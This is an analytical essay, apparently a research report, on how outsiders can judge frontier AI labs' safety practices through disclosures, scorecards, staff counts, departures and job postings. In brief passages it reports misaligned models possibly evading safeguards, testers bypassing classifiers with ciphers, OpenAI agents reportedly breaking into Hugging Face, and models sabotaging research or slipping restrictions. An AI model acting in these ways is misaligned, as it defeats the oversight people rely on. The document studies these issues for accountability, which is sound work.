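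The Baker panel distinguished personal safety, which concerns hazards such as falls and vehicle accidents that injure one or two people at a time, from process safety, which concerns the leaks, fires and explosions that can destroy a plant. BP had relied mainly on injury rates to judge both, and when those rates improved, it concluded that its control of major hazards was acceptable. But a refinery can reduce falls by fixing its handrails and still have a faulty level gauge on a tower full of fuel. Injuries were common enough to count, but explosions were so rare that a year without one was little evidence of process safety.

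An AI lab could make the same mistake with complaints about rude or false answers. These complaints are frequent and easy to count, and a lab might reduce them every year without learning whether its model would sabotage the lab's research if given the chance.

An AI lab is also much harder to examine than a refinery. The Baker panel could visit the sites and question workers, and US law already required refineries to record injuries. Engineers could also learn from decades of earlier explosions. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for counting leaks and other smaller failures that might lead to a major accident. AI labs could count similar near misses, such as a model's attempts to get around its restrictions, but they haven't yet agreed on how.

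Outsiders do occasionally see that a safety practice has prevented something. When OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, they learned that its tests had stopped a model. They found out largely because a release was already planned. A lab can drop a model that nobody was expecting without announcing it.

### Some secrecy protects the public

Security staff have a strong argument for saying little, because an attacker who knows which computers a lab monitors also knows which are unmonitored. The AI system itself may be another attacker. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, acknowledge that details of a lab's safeguards could help misaligned models evade them.

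But labs have let selected outsiders examine their safeguards. David Rein, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have also given government testers in Britain and the United States non-public versions of their classifiers, programs that screen for misuse. The testers found ways around them, including attacks that used ciphers, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues describe both cases without explaining how to repeat the attacks, so the public can know that the tests took place and that testers found faults.

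Security justifies keeping a lab's weak points secret, but it is a much weaker reason for refusing to say whether or when anyone independent has looked for them. SSI's website has no information about independent testing, so readers can't tell from it whether any has taken place.

### Suppliers and customers have little need to ask

A chip supplier or a utility can do business with a lab without knowing how the lab tests its models for deception. Customers may care more, especially if a faulty model could harm their business, but they mostly buy a model for what it can do. Investors can ask for private briefings but have no duty to publish what they hear. SSI has no product, so it has no customers to ask about its safety practices.

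A lab also has reasons not to volunteer the information. Charnock and colleagues point out that figures on how a lab divides its compute could reveal its research strategy to competitors. If a lab admits that its models work with little human supervision, it may attract regulators or bad publicity.

Employees know the most about a lab's safety practices, but they may have a lot to lose by talking about them. The people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs, their shares in OpenAI, or both. At the time, OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements under which they could lose their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, refused to sign and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million, according to a New York Times story reprinted in the NZ Herald. After these terms became public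 in May 2024, OpenAI said it would drop them and release former employees from them.

Governments can require disclosure where the market doesn't. Charnock and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and to submit summaries every quarter. A European code of practice asks developers to describe how they have used each model, including in their own research. Neither specifies which details about internal use should be public, so officials may learn much more than everyone else.

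### The GPT-4 test in India

Microsoft is a partial exception among business partners, because it built OpenAI's models into its own products and shared responsibility for reviewing them. In a document for the British government, Microsoft wrote that it had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before release. This appears to be the document that AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists as *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response (Microsoft)* (2023) and dates to 26 October 2023. A reported breach of this procedure shows how long a breach can stay hidden, even when ordinary users have seen its effects.

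In 2022 Microsoft was testing a chatbot in its Bing search engine in India. By late November a user had complained on Microsoft's own forum about the chatbot's behaviour. Few people noticed until after the Western launch in February 2023. Al-Sibai reports in *Microsoft Seems To Have Quietly Tested Bing AI in India Months Ago* that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus then drew attention to the evidence. Fortune (2023) reported that Indian users appeared to have used the chatbot months before everyone else. Microsoft told Semafor that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". Outsiders knew about the 2022 tests within months, but they did not know which model the chatbot was using or whether anyone should have approved it first.

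In June 2024, Kokotajlo told The New York Times that some OpenAI employees believed the Indian version contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released, and that he had heard Microsoft had gone ahead without the safety board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model and said Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the board had approved it.

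More witnesses came forward in 2026. The New Yorker reported in April that an employee had asked Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, told the magazine that the episode "was kind of completely ignored". In May, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified in Musk's lawsuit that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the Deployment Safety Board evaluated it, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). Courthouse News reported that she thought the launch showed OpenAI failing to uphold its own safety processes.

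Microsoft has acknowledged that it tested a chatbot in India. The 2022 version probably used GPT-4, and the review was probably incomplete, because Campbell said so under oath and Hilton worked at OpenAI at the time. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* adds that Microsoft has since confirmed the use of GPT-4, but it quotes no statement from the company. It also reports that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, the decision to proceed was mainly Microsoft's, and the case is better evidence of how OpenAI responded to a breach than of its willingness to commit one.

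Campbell told the court that the model itself did not present a huge risk. She worried about the precedent, because more powerful models would need a process that people reliably followed. Since there was no serious harm, outsiders also had little reason to investigate. Kokotajlo's public account came about 18 months after the first complaint on the forum, and the first court testimony came two years after that.

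In its document for the British government, Microsoft listed GPT-4 among the models that had gone through the joint review. That may well be true, because the review could have followed the test in India. But an official who read the document in 2023 would have had no reason to suspect that a test had come before the review.

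## What do scorecards of AI companies measure?

The Superalignment pledge and the GPT-4 test in India are single cases, and both involve OpenAI. Scorecards are broader because researchers ask the same questions about many companies. But companies report most of the evidence themselves, so a company's score depends on what it chooses to publish as well as what it does.

Three recent scorecards cover safety practices. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on how responsibly they develop AI. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored how much 13 companies disclose about their main foundation model, a general-purpose model on which people build other products. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary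 Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for published evidence that 16 companies had kept promises they made to the US government in 2023 and 2024.

| | Safety grades | Transparency scores | White House promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 13 | 16 |
| Indicators | 37, in six domains | 100, in three domains | 30, for eight promises |
| Evidence | Mainly public documents, plus a company survey | Reports by 7 companies; researchers' searches for the other 6 | Only what the companies published |
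| Period | Up to 3 June 2026 | 2025 | Up to 31 December 2024 |
| Highest | C+ (Anthropic) | 95 out of 100 (IBM) | 83% (OpenAI) |
| Lowest | F (xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral) | 14 out of 100 (xAI, Midjourney) | 13% (Apple) |

### What a failing grade means

The Future of Life Institute collected system documentation, research papers, policies, press reports and the results of outside tests. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai answered it, but the other four didn't. The experts then graded the companies in each domain and decided for themselves how much to weight each indicator.

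The risk assessment domain covers tests for dangerous capabilities, access for outside testers and rewards for people who report faults. The information sharing domain covers what companies publish about their models, how they report incidents, which international codes they have signed and how they engage with regulation.

| Company | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Answered the survey |
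|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | B- | C+ | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | F | No |
| xAI | D | D- | No |
| DeepSeek | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | D- | F | No |

No company did better on risk assessment than on information sharing. On the index's scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0, the averages are about 1.0 for risk assessment and 1.6 for information sharing. These grades aren't enough to conclude that AI companies talk about safety more than they practise it. A company gets credit for information sharing by signing a code or filling in the institute's own survey, neither of which takes much safety work, and the experts can only grade risk assessments they know about.

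An F in risk assessment could therefore mean that a company ran no serious tests, or that it ran them and published nothing. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to distinguish "between poor transparency and poor strategy and implementation". The previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), listed limited disclosure as one cause of the gap between the top three companies and the rest.

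Z.ai received an F for existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as people. In the survey, Z.ai wrote that it has an internal strategy for such systems but hasn't published it. If that is true, the F may be too harsh. But a company with no strategy could give the same answer, and the experts had no way to check.

The survey and other disclosures produced some information that companies had little reason to volunteer. OpenAI indicated that outside testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". This admission is more credible than a boast because it invites criticism. No other company disclosed how its outside tests related to internal deployment, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI's practice is unusual or whether other companies do the same without disclosing it.

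Some of the index's evidence comes from four sets of safety tests that researchers outside the companies can run on public models. Mistral and DeepSeek did poorly on them. The results show how a finished model behaves, but not how its developer tested it or who decided to release it. For those practices, the institute had to assume that official reports were true. It could not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

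### Do companies disclose more about safety than about compute?

The transparency scores seem to contradict the claim that safety practices are harder to see than capability inputs. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose the least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. On average, companies met 26% of the indicators for compute, 32% for risks, and 37% for risk mitigations.

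| Company | Compute (9 indicators) | Risks (5 indicators) | Mitigations (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Meta | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Average of all 13 | 26% | 32% | 37% |

IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, raise the compute average considerably because both met all nine indicators. Without them, the averages are 12% for compute, 25% for risks and 33% for mitigations. IBM and Writer were also the only companies to disclose how much compute their final training run used. Nine of the 13 companies named their compute provider, but six of these were large firms confirming that they used their own machines.

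Companies may also be getting more secretive about compute. In 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed using 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but it gave no such figure in 2025. Across all topics, the average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just over 40 in 2025.

That fall overstates the change in companies' behaviour. Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made some of the others stricter. In 2025 they also scored six companies that hadn't agreed to submit a report, whereas in 2024 they scored only companies that had. Still, Meta lost 29 points and OpenAI 14, and Wan and colleagues found cases of companies no longer disclosing something they used to publish.

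The comparison between compute and safety also depends on how demanding the indicators are. A company can meet one of the risk indicators by listing the risks it considered, and nine of the 13 did so. Only four tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out, and three published an evaluation of how well their mitigations worked. Most of the compute indicators require specific facts, such as the energy a training run consumed, so a general description isn't enough to meet them.

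Comparing safety with capabilities, rather than with compute, shows a different pattern. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, while four published risk tests at release. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap, with all 16 companies in their sample reporting their models' capabilities but only five reporting safety evaluations. Publishing good capability results helps a company sell its model, whereas publishing evidence of risk may help someone sue it.

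### Who else holds the evidence?

The transparency scores measure what companies disclose, not what outsiders know. In 2025 xAI met one of the nine compute indicators, by confirming that it used its own machines. But outsiders could estimate its computing capacity from utility records and satellite images of its Memphis sites.

xAI met none of the ten indicators for risks and mitigations, and here no utility or satellite could fill the gap. The experts who graded it for the Future of Life Institute a year later found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They couldn't rule out that xAI had one, because a safety team needs no permit.

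OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, disclose quite a lot about risks and mitigations and almost nothing about compute. Yet outsiders may be more certain about the size of a data centre these companies use than about how well they test their models. Wan and colleagues found that only IBM had published the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluation, and that no company had done this for its mitigations. Unless outside evaluators or auditors have had access, readers of the other companies' results have to trust that those companies chose fair tests and reported them fully.

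Five companies did name the outside parties they had contracted to evaluate risks, which is useful because a named evaluator can contradict a false claim. But the Future of Life Institute's experts found that almost no company had obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had offered to pay some of their outside testers. Payment may make a tester reluctant to publish bad news about a client, even if the test itself is honest.

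The claim that inputs are easier to see is therefore true only in a narrower sense. Companies say little about compute and somewhat more about safety, but outsiders hold evidence of compute, while few of them can check what companies say about safety.

Outside evidence is weaker for the compute that went into a single model. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose least about the models that, by Epoch AI's estimates, probably used the most compute. For those models, outsiders have only the estimates. They also can't see how a lab divides its compute among its teams, as the Superalignment case showed. Disclosing that division is one of the nine compute indicators and the one that matters most for safety. IBM, Writer and DeepSeek met it.

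Training data is important to a model's capabilities but hard to see from outside. Companies met only 15% of the indicators on the size, content and accessibility of their data. A lab can copy public web pages without buying anything, so there may be no supplier to ask. Purchased data is easier to trace. The press has reported many licensing deals between publishers and AI companies, although only IBM named the licensed sources it used. Hidden data weakens any general claim that everything behind a model's capabilities is visible, but not the narrower claim about compute, talent and capital.

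### Promises to protect model weights

Security gives a clearer test, because 16 companies made the same promise to protect model weights they had not released. The promise was one of eight voluntary commitments that seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, accepted at the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

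Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Three of these covered whether the company stored model weights in a secure environment, had a programme to detect insider threats, and gave access only to staff who needed it. Two researchers scored each company separately, and the whole team settled any disagreements. They used only what the companies had published and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis.

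The companies scored an average of 53% across all eight commitments but 17% on model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators for model weights, and Amazon and Google each met one.

A table in the same paper gives an average of 23%. The difference comes entirely from the data company Palantir, which scores 100% in the table but is listed in the text among the companies that scored zero. The lower average is more likely to be right, since no company received full marks according to the text. By either average, companies disclosed less about protecting their weights than about any other commitment.

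The 11 companies that scored zero may have protected their model weights as promised but not disclosed how. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and it didn't cover security. Some of the companies also develop few models of their own, so they have little to protect. The commitments were vague, which helps explain why the two researchers initially agreed on only 76% of the scores.

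Companies have good reason to keep details of their security secret, but that doesn't fully explain the zeros. At least one company had disclosed each of the three measures, apparently without thinking that this would help thieves.

Disclosure improved soon afterwards. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that eight of the 13 companies they assessed described measures to prevent theft of their model weights, and that some had made new disclosures because of the index. The two samples differ, so the figures don't measure a trend exactly. They also don't show that security improved, because a company could earn the point by describing measures it had taken years earlier.

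Companies' willingness to engage also affected the rest of their transparency scores. Wan and colleagues sent each company its initial scores and invited corrections. The average had risen by almost ten points by the end, although the companies had mostly just clarified or added to their disclosures.

### Counting published safety research

Published research seems a more direct measure of safety work, since someone has to do the research before a company can publish it. The Future of Life Institute includes it as an indicator under existential safety. The institute started with the records of AI Lab Watch, a website that tracked AI companies' safety research until September 2025, then added later work and companies the site had not covered.

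Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ for existential safety, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The experts found no explicit strategy for controlling very advanced AI at any of the top three. According to the institute, these three scored higher than the rest only because they had a stronger record of research and of support for outside researchers.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler measure, whether a company had published any evidence of advancing AI safety research. Twelve of the 16 companies had, including Apple, which met only four of the 30 indicators and had the lowest total score. A yes-or-no indicator like this gives the same credit for a small research effort as for a large one.

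Counting papers would separate the companies better, but the count would still combine two things:

papers published = research projects × share of projects published

Suppose one lab completes 100 safety projects and publishes 10% of them, while another completes 20 and publishes 75%. A scorecard that counts papers would rank the second lab higher, with 15 papers to the first lab's 10, even though it completed a fifth as many projects. To correct for this, an outsider would need to know what share of its research each lab publishes, and usually only the lab knows that.

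The same problem affects changes over time. If a lab's count falls by half, the lab may have moved researchers to other work or decided that its results were too valuable to give to competitors. Labs may also publish a paper that attracts recruits but withhold one that reveals a weakness in a current model. The research on safetywashing also found that some work that companies present as safety research mainly tracks general capabilities.

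A paper count measures what a lab contributes to other people's safety work better than it measures how careful the lab is with its own models. Competitors can adopt a published method and academics can find its mistakes, while an unpublished method helps only the lab that has it. A lab could therefore be careful with its own models and still deserve a low score for its contribution to the field.

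### How would a product-free lab score?

None of the three samples includes SSI, which is unsurprising given how the companies were selected. The Future of Life Institute mainly chooses companies that have deployed highly capable models, guided by a public ranking of models. Wan and colleagues left out developers that had not released a foundation model in 2025. Wang and colleagues covered companies that had signed the White House commitments, and 15 of the 16 had signed before SSI existed.

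Anyone scoring SSI would first have to decide how to handle questions about products. Of the 100 transparency indicators, 36 concern a model's use and effects after release, such as how many people use it. If SSI received zero for these, it would lose points for not publishing statistics about a product it doesn't have.

Giving companies credit for commitments that don't apply to them can be just as misleading. Wang and colleagues did this, so a company with no audio or image models could get full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images. This helped make labelling the highest-scoring commitment, with an average of 92%. Under the same rule, SSI would do very well on product safety because it has no products, and its total would depend more on the scoring rule than on anything it had done.

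A fairer scorecard would keep only the indicators that make sense for a lab without a product. That would leave about 12 of the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators, made up of most of those on safety frameworks, existential safety and governance. They include whether a lab has published a plan for controlling advanced AI, whether it monitors its models during internal use, and whether it protects employees who report problems. SSI has published almost nothing that would earn credit on these.

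A low score would still be weak evidence of careless work. SSI has published no models or papers about its capabilities either, so its silence about safety may be part of a general policy of secrecy. Suppose 90% of careful labs with such a policy would publish no safety research, as would 95% of careless ones. An outsider who started at even odds would then see the silence and put the chance that the lab is careful at about 49%. The same silence would be more worrying at a lab that regularly published its capability results, because a general policy of secrecy wouldn't explain it as well.

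A company also has less excuse for not publishing a document that would reveal none of its research. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM put the cost of its model at only about $10 million and may have had less to hide than a frontier lab. A whistleblowing policy would reveal even less than IBM's disclosures, since it tells employees where to report a concern and how the company will protect them. SSI could publish one without giving competitors any clue to its methods. But failing to publish one would hardly set SSI apart, because only two of the nine companies in the safety index, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published theirs.

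## What can the hiring and loss of safety staff show?

Scorecards rely heavily on what a lab writes about itself. A lab has less control over what outsiders learn about its staff, because researchers had careers before they joined and some of them talk after they leave. Outsiders can use this information to estimate how many people at a lab can do safety work. People who leave sometimes also describe how the lab treats that work.

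### How an outsider would count

An outsider starts by collecting names from LinkedIn profiles, personal websites, hiring announcements and the author lists of papers. Labs also credit contributors in the reports they publish with new models, and open letters often list signatories with their employers. None of these sources is complete, so the outsider has to merge them. The outsider also has to check the dates, because a paper usually names the lab where an author did the work, and the author may have left before publication.

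The next step is to check each person's background. The best evidence is usually a past paper on alignment, red-teaming or interpretability, which is the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. Having worked on a safety team also counts. A job at a safety organisation such as METR is weaker evidence, because such organisations also employ managers and recruiters.

An outsider should record a person's current job separately from their research background. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026, would have been easy to misclassify. According to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026), he co-wrote OpenAI research on interpretability, so most counts would give him a safety background. But he had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a language model develops its basic abilities, and moved to safety research only a week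 before he resigned.

A lab with twenty experienced alignment researchers could do serious alignment work that would probably be difficult without them. But the headcount doesn't show whether they work on alignment now, have enough compute, or could stop a dangerous project. For example, the size of OpenAI's Superalignment team in early 2024 gave no sign that the team was short of compute.

A lab may also want safety researchers for reasons other than safety. They know how to train large models, which is useful for building products, and hiring well-known ones helps with recruitment. A careless lab might therefore hire some of the same people as a careful one.

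### Errors in the count

Job titles are often too vague to show who works on safety. Apollo Research's *Team* page lists many of the safety organisation's staff as "Member of Technical Staff". Large AI labs use the same title for people who do very different work. For example, The Org's *Daniel Levy* lists the SSI co-founder as a Member of Technical Staff at OpenAI from 2022 to 2024, while Globes' *SSI Israel hires first senior researchers* reports that he led OpenAI's optimisation team.

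Titles can also be out of date. In April 2025 Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's Preparedness team, announced on LinkedIn that three weeks earlier he had become an "intern" working on healthcare applications. The team's job was to track catastrophic risks from OpenAI's models. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that OpenAI had also moved his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry, to another job without a public announcement. A spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the preparedness work. An outsider who followed only the original team might have recorded a sharp fall in safety staff, even if just as many people were doing the work.

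Many researchers work on both safety and capabilities. If 30 researchers each spend a tenth of their time on safety, a lab can truthfully say that 30 people work on it, but their time adds up to only three full-time jobs.

A lab can also describe its work so that all its staff count as safety researchers. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) writes that it approaches safety and capabilities "in tandem" and that a safe superintelligence is its sole focus. By that description, all of its 50 or more employees work on safety. An outsider who counted only the publicly known members of a separate safety team would get zero. Neither figure is much use for comparing SSI with a lab that divides its staff differently.

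Press reports add further errors. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* calls Coxon's exit the latest in a string of resignations by "safety-focused researchers", but also says he specialised in pretraining. Counting such reports would overstate Anthropic's loss of safety staff.

### SSI's known staff

SSI's staff are unusually hard to count because the company discourages them from naming it on LinkedIn, according to people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, as summarised by JNS. Globes' *SSI hiring dozens in Israel* (2025) reported that the Israeli employees didn't mention SSI on social media and that many worked from home for confidentiality. The company was also recruiting in Israel by word of mouth among friends, without outside recruiters who might have known whom it was looking for.

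Press reports and public profiles still identify at least seven people who have worked at SSI, including two who have left.

| Person | Background | Published alignment or security work |
|---|---|---|
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist at OpenAI, co-leader of Superalignment | Alignment |
| Daniel Levy | Optimisation research at OpenAI | Data privacy |
| Yair Carmon | Lecturer at Tel Aviv University in machine learning and optimisation | Resistance to manipulated inputs |
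| Yaron Brodsky | Software developer at Google, AI photo editing | None reported |
| Nitzan Tor | Prize-winning mathematician, algorithmic trading | None reported |
| Shahar Papini (left) | Software engineer at Waze and the blockchain company StarkWare | Cryptography |
| Daniel Gross (left) | Investor, former AI executive at Apple | None reported |

Of the five who are not known to have left, only Sutskever has clearly published alignment work. He co-wrote the Superalignment team's 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one. Carmon co-wrote a 2019 paper on making image classifiers harder to fool with small changes to a picture. Levy worked on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what a model can reveal about any individual in its training data. Both subjects are relevant to security, but neither is about systems that pursue the wrong goals. The count is therefore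 one if only alignment work qualifies, or three if security-related work does too.

These five people are at most a tenth of SSI's staff. If the company has exactly 50 employees, including all five, then between 1 and 46 of them (2% to 92%) have published alignment work. Under the broad definition, the range is 6% to 96%. We can't narrow these ranges much using the five known employees because they are not a random sample. Two are founders, and the names of the other three come from a single Globes article published in March 2025. Any of those three may have left since, and a patient search of personal websites and recent papers would probably find other employees.

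Even a full list of a lab's staff might not show who works on safety. An industry executive told Globes that SSI had no team leaders and that everyone worked on a common project. An outsider would also miss capable alignment researchers who had never published.

Sutskever is the best evidence from the list. He has worked on alignment and, as chief executive of SSI, presumably can stop a project, an authority Leike lacked at OpenAI. But he may also be able to overrule anyone there who disagrees with him about safety.

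### When people give their reasons

A researcher may resign to earn more money or to rest, so a departure alone is weak evidence about safety. It is stronger evidence when the person gives reasons, especially specific ones that others can check.

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI within hours of Sutskever announcing his own departure, according to Ynetnews. Sutskever wrote in his farewell post that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI. The post gave no sign that he had gathered evidence against Altman. Leike wrote publicly that safety had come second to products and complained that his team lacked compute.

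Leike's complaint about compute was specific enough for a reporter to check with people who knew the team's work. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, which may have made it easier for him to criticise OpenAI, but those people backed him up.

Coxon gave much broader reasons when he left Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a post quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He had moved to Anthropic earlier that year partly because of its reputation for safety. He resigned two months before he would have earned the right to keep his equity. Someone with only mild doubts would probably have waited, so his timing is good evidence that he was sincere.

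His resignation is weaker evidence about Anthropic's safety practices. He objected mainly to the race towards superintelligence, and he might have objected to it even at a lab with excellent tests if he thought no existing test was good enough. A pretraining researcher may also see little of how the lab tests its models or protects their weights.

The response from inside Anthropic was more informative about its alignment work. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. He presumably meant a plan for keeping superintelligent systems safe. The Free Press Journal reports that Hubinger also put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, unless regulation gets stronger or the labs agree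 to slow down.

Hubinger knows the alignment work first-hand and had no obvious reason to make his employer look unprepared. Someone in his position also felt able to write this publicly, which is mildly reassuring because staff would make fewer such remarks at a lab that punished them. An outsider who tracked only departures would have missed his statement, which was the most useful one that week.

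### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dismissal is harder to interpret than a resignation because both sides have reputations to protect. On 1 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who worked on safety. It accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).

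A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. They feared the way the company had communicated their dismissal would discourage colleagues from speaking freely about safety, as the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. They also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

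Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR that summer while METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

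Balesni gave a similar account. He said OpenAI had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI replied on 9 October in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' letter described, and it denied firing them or anyone else for raising safety concerns. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. It did not say what information the three had mishandled.

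Both accounts may be partly true. Korbak's job required him to share information with METR, but OpenAI could still have had reasonable rules about what he shared and how. A careful lab would dismiss someone who leaked material that could help an attacker, but a lab that wanted less scrutiny could use the same rules as a pretext. Companies rarely publish the details of a dismissal, so OpenAI's refusal to give them doesn't help outsiders decide between these explanations.

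Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, which outsiders can check against what OpenAI did next. On 19 November Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, mentioned a forthcoming post on OpenAI's "new somewhat embedded evaluators", so OpenAI had not ended outside access altogether. This counts slightly against the idea that it fired the three to escape scrutiny, although OpenAI was facing so much criticism that it might have admitted evaluators anyway.

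### Why staff leave quietly

Employees who leave a lab must normally still protect its confidential information. A non-disparagement agreement also forbids criticism, even if it reveals no secrets. OpenAI's promise in 2024 to drop such terms did not free former staff to publish internal documents. A former employee may therefore be free to call a lab reckless but not to describe the failed test that convinced them. This may be one reason public complaints are often too general for outsiders to check.

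Equity can delay or prevent a complaint. Few people would resign two months before their shares vest, as Coxon did, and those who wait are likely to stay quiet until then. Former employees who have kept their shares also lose money if their criticism lowers the company's value. Current employees can also stay quiet for fear of dismissal. Wang warned that OpenAI's remaining staff would conclude that they could be dismissed next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. If she is right, a lab's staff could complain less as its safety practices got worse.

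Outsiders learn even less from staff at small labs. A reporter can quote an unnamed employee of a lab with thousands of staff without revealing who it is, but at a company of 50 people the managers might guess. SSI recruits through friends, which may also make its staff reluctant to embarrass one another.

The two known departures from SSI reveal little about safety. Mark Zuckerberg persuaded Gross to join Meta, and Papini left to co-found Attestable, a startup expected to verify that data is authentic, according to Globes' *SSI exec leaves to found AI startup in Tel Aviv*. Neither is reported to have given a safety reason. Both took prominent new jobs, which is probably why the press noticed. If an SSI researcher who had never named the company on LinkedIn resigned and took a year off, outsiders might never learn of it.

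The absence of public protest is therefore only weak evidence in SSI's favour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 employees of a careless lab would resign publicly over safety each year, compared with 1 in 1,000 at a careful lab. A careless lab with 1,000 staff would almost certainly have at least one such resignation in a year. With 50 staff, a careless lab would have none about 60% of the time and a careful one about 95% of the time. Seeing no resignations would then favour the lab being careful by a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. If secrecy and money kept nine out of ten of these people quiet, the ratio would fall to about 1.05, which would move an outsider from even odds to only 51%.

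## What do security job postings show?

Outsiders learn about a lab's safety work from departures only after the fact, if at all. They can learn about one safety practice, security, earlier from job postings. A lab has to tell candidates what a job involves, and it often has to advertise security jobs publicly because people who can catch an intruder or find a hidden microphone also work for banks, governments and other technology companies. Alignment is a smaller field, so a lab can approach the researchers it wants directly.

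A job posting is a self-reported trace, but the lab writes it for applicants rather than critics. The lab also has some reason to be accurate, since a new employee may leave if the job differs from the posting.

### Postings from Magic and OpenAI

Magic is a small San Francisco company that wants to build safe artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system that matches people at most intellectual work. Its job posting for a *Member of Technical Staff, Security Engineer* is unusually clear about what the engineer might protect, listing "model weights, research artifacts, datasets, and production infrastructure". The threats it lists include exfiltration, which means copying data out of the company, and lateral movement, in which an intruder who controls one machine uses it to reach others. Magic expects AI systems to carry out some of the attacks. It also lists "autonomous model behavior"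 as a threat, so the engineer may have to guard against the company's own models too.

Magic's posting reveals some things the company probably didn't set out to announce. The engineer will work with an alignment team and a sandboxing team, so readers learn that both exist. Candidates must be willing to respond to critical incidents at any time and need sound judgment when working "independently and without oversight". At a small company, these requirements suggest that few people share the security work, although they may just be standard wording. The salary range of $225,000 to $550,000 could fit either a mid-level engineer or a very senior one.

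Magic doesn't say how many security staff it has, who manages them, or whether they could delay a training run. Its job posting lists protecting weights among the things the engineer "might work on", so the weights could already be secure or could have little protection so far.

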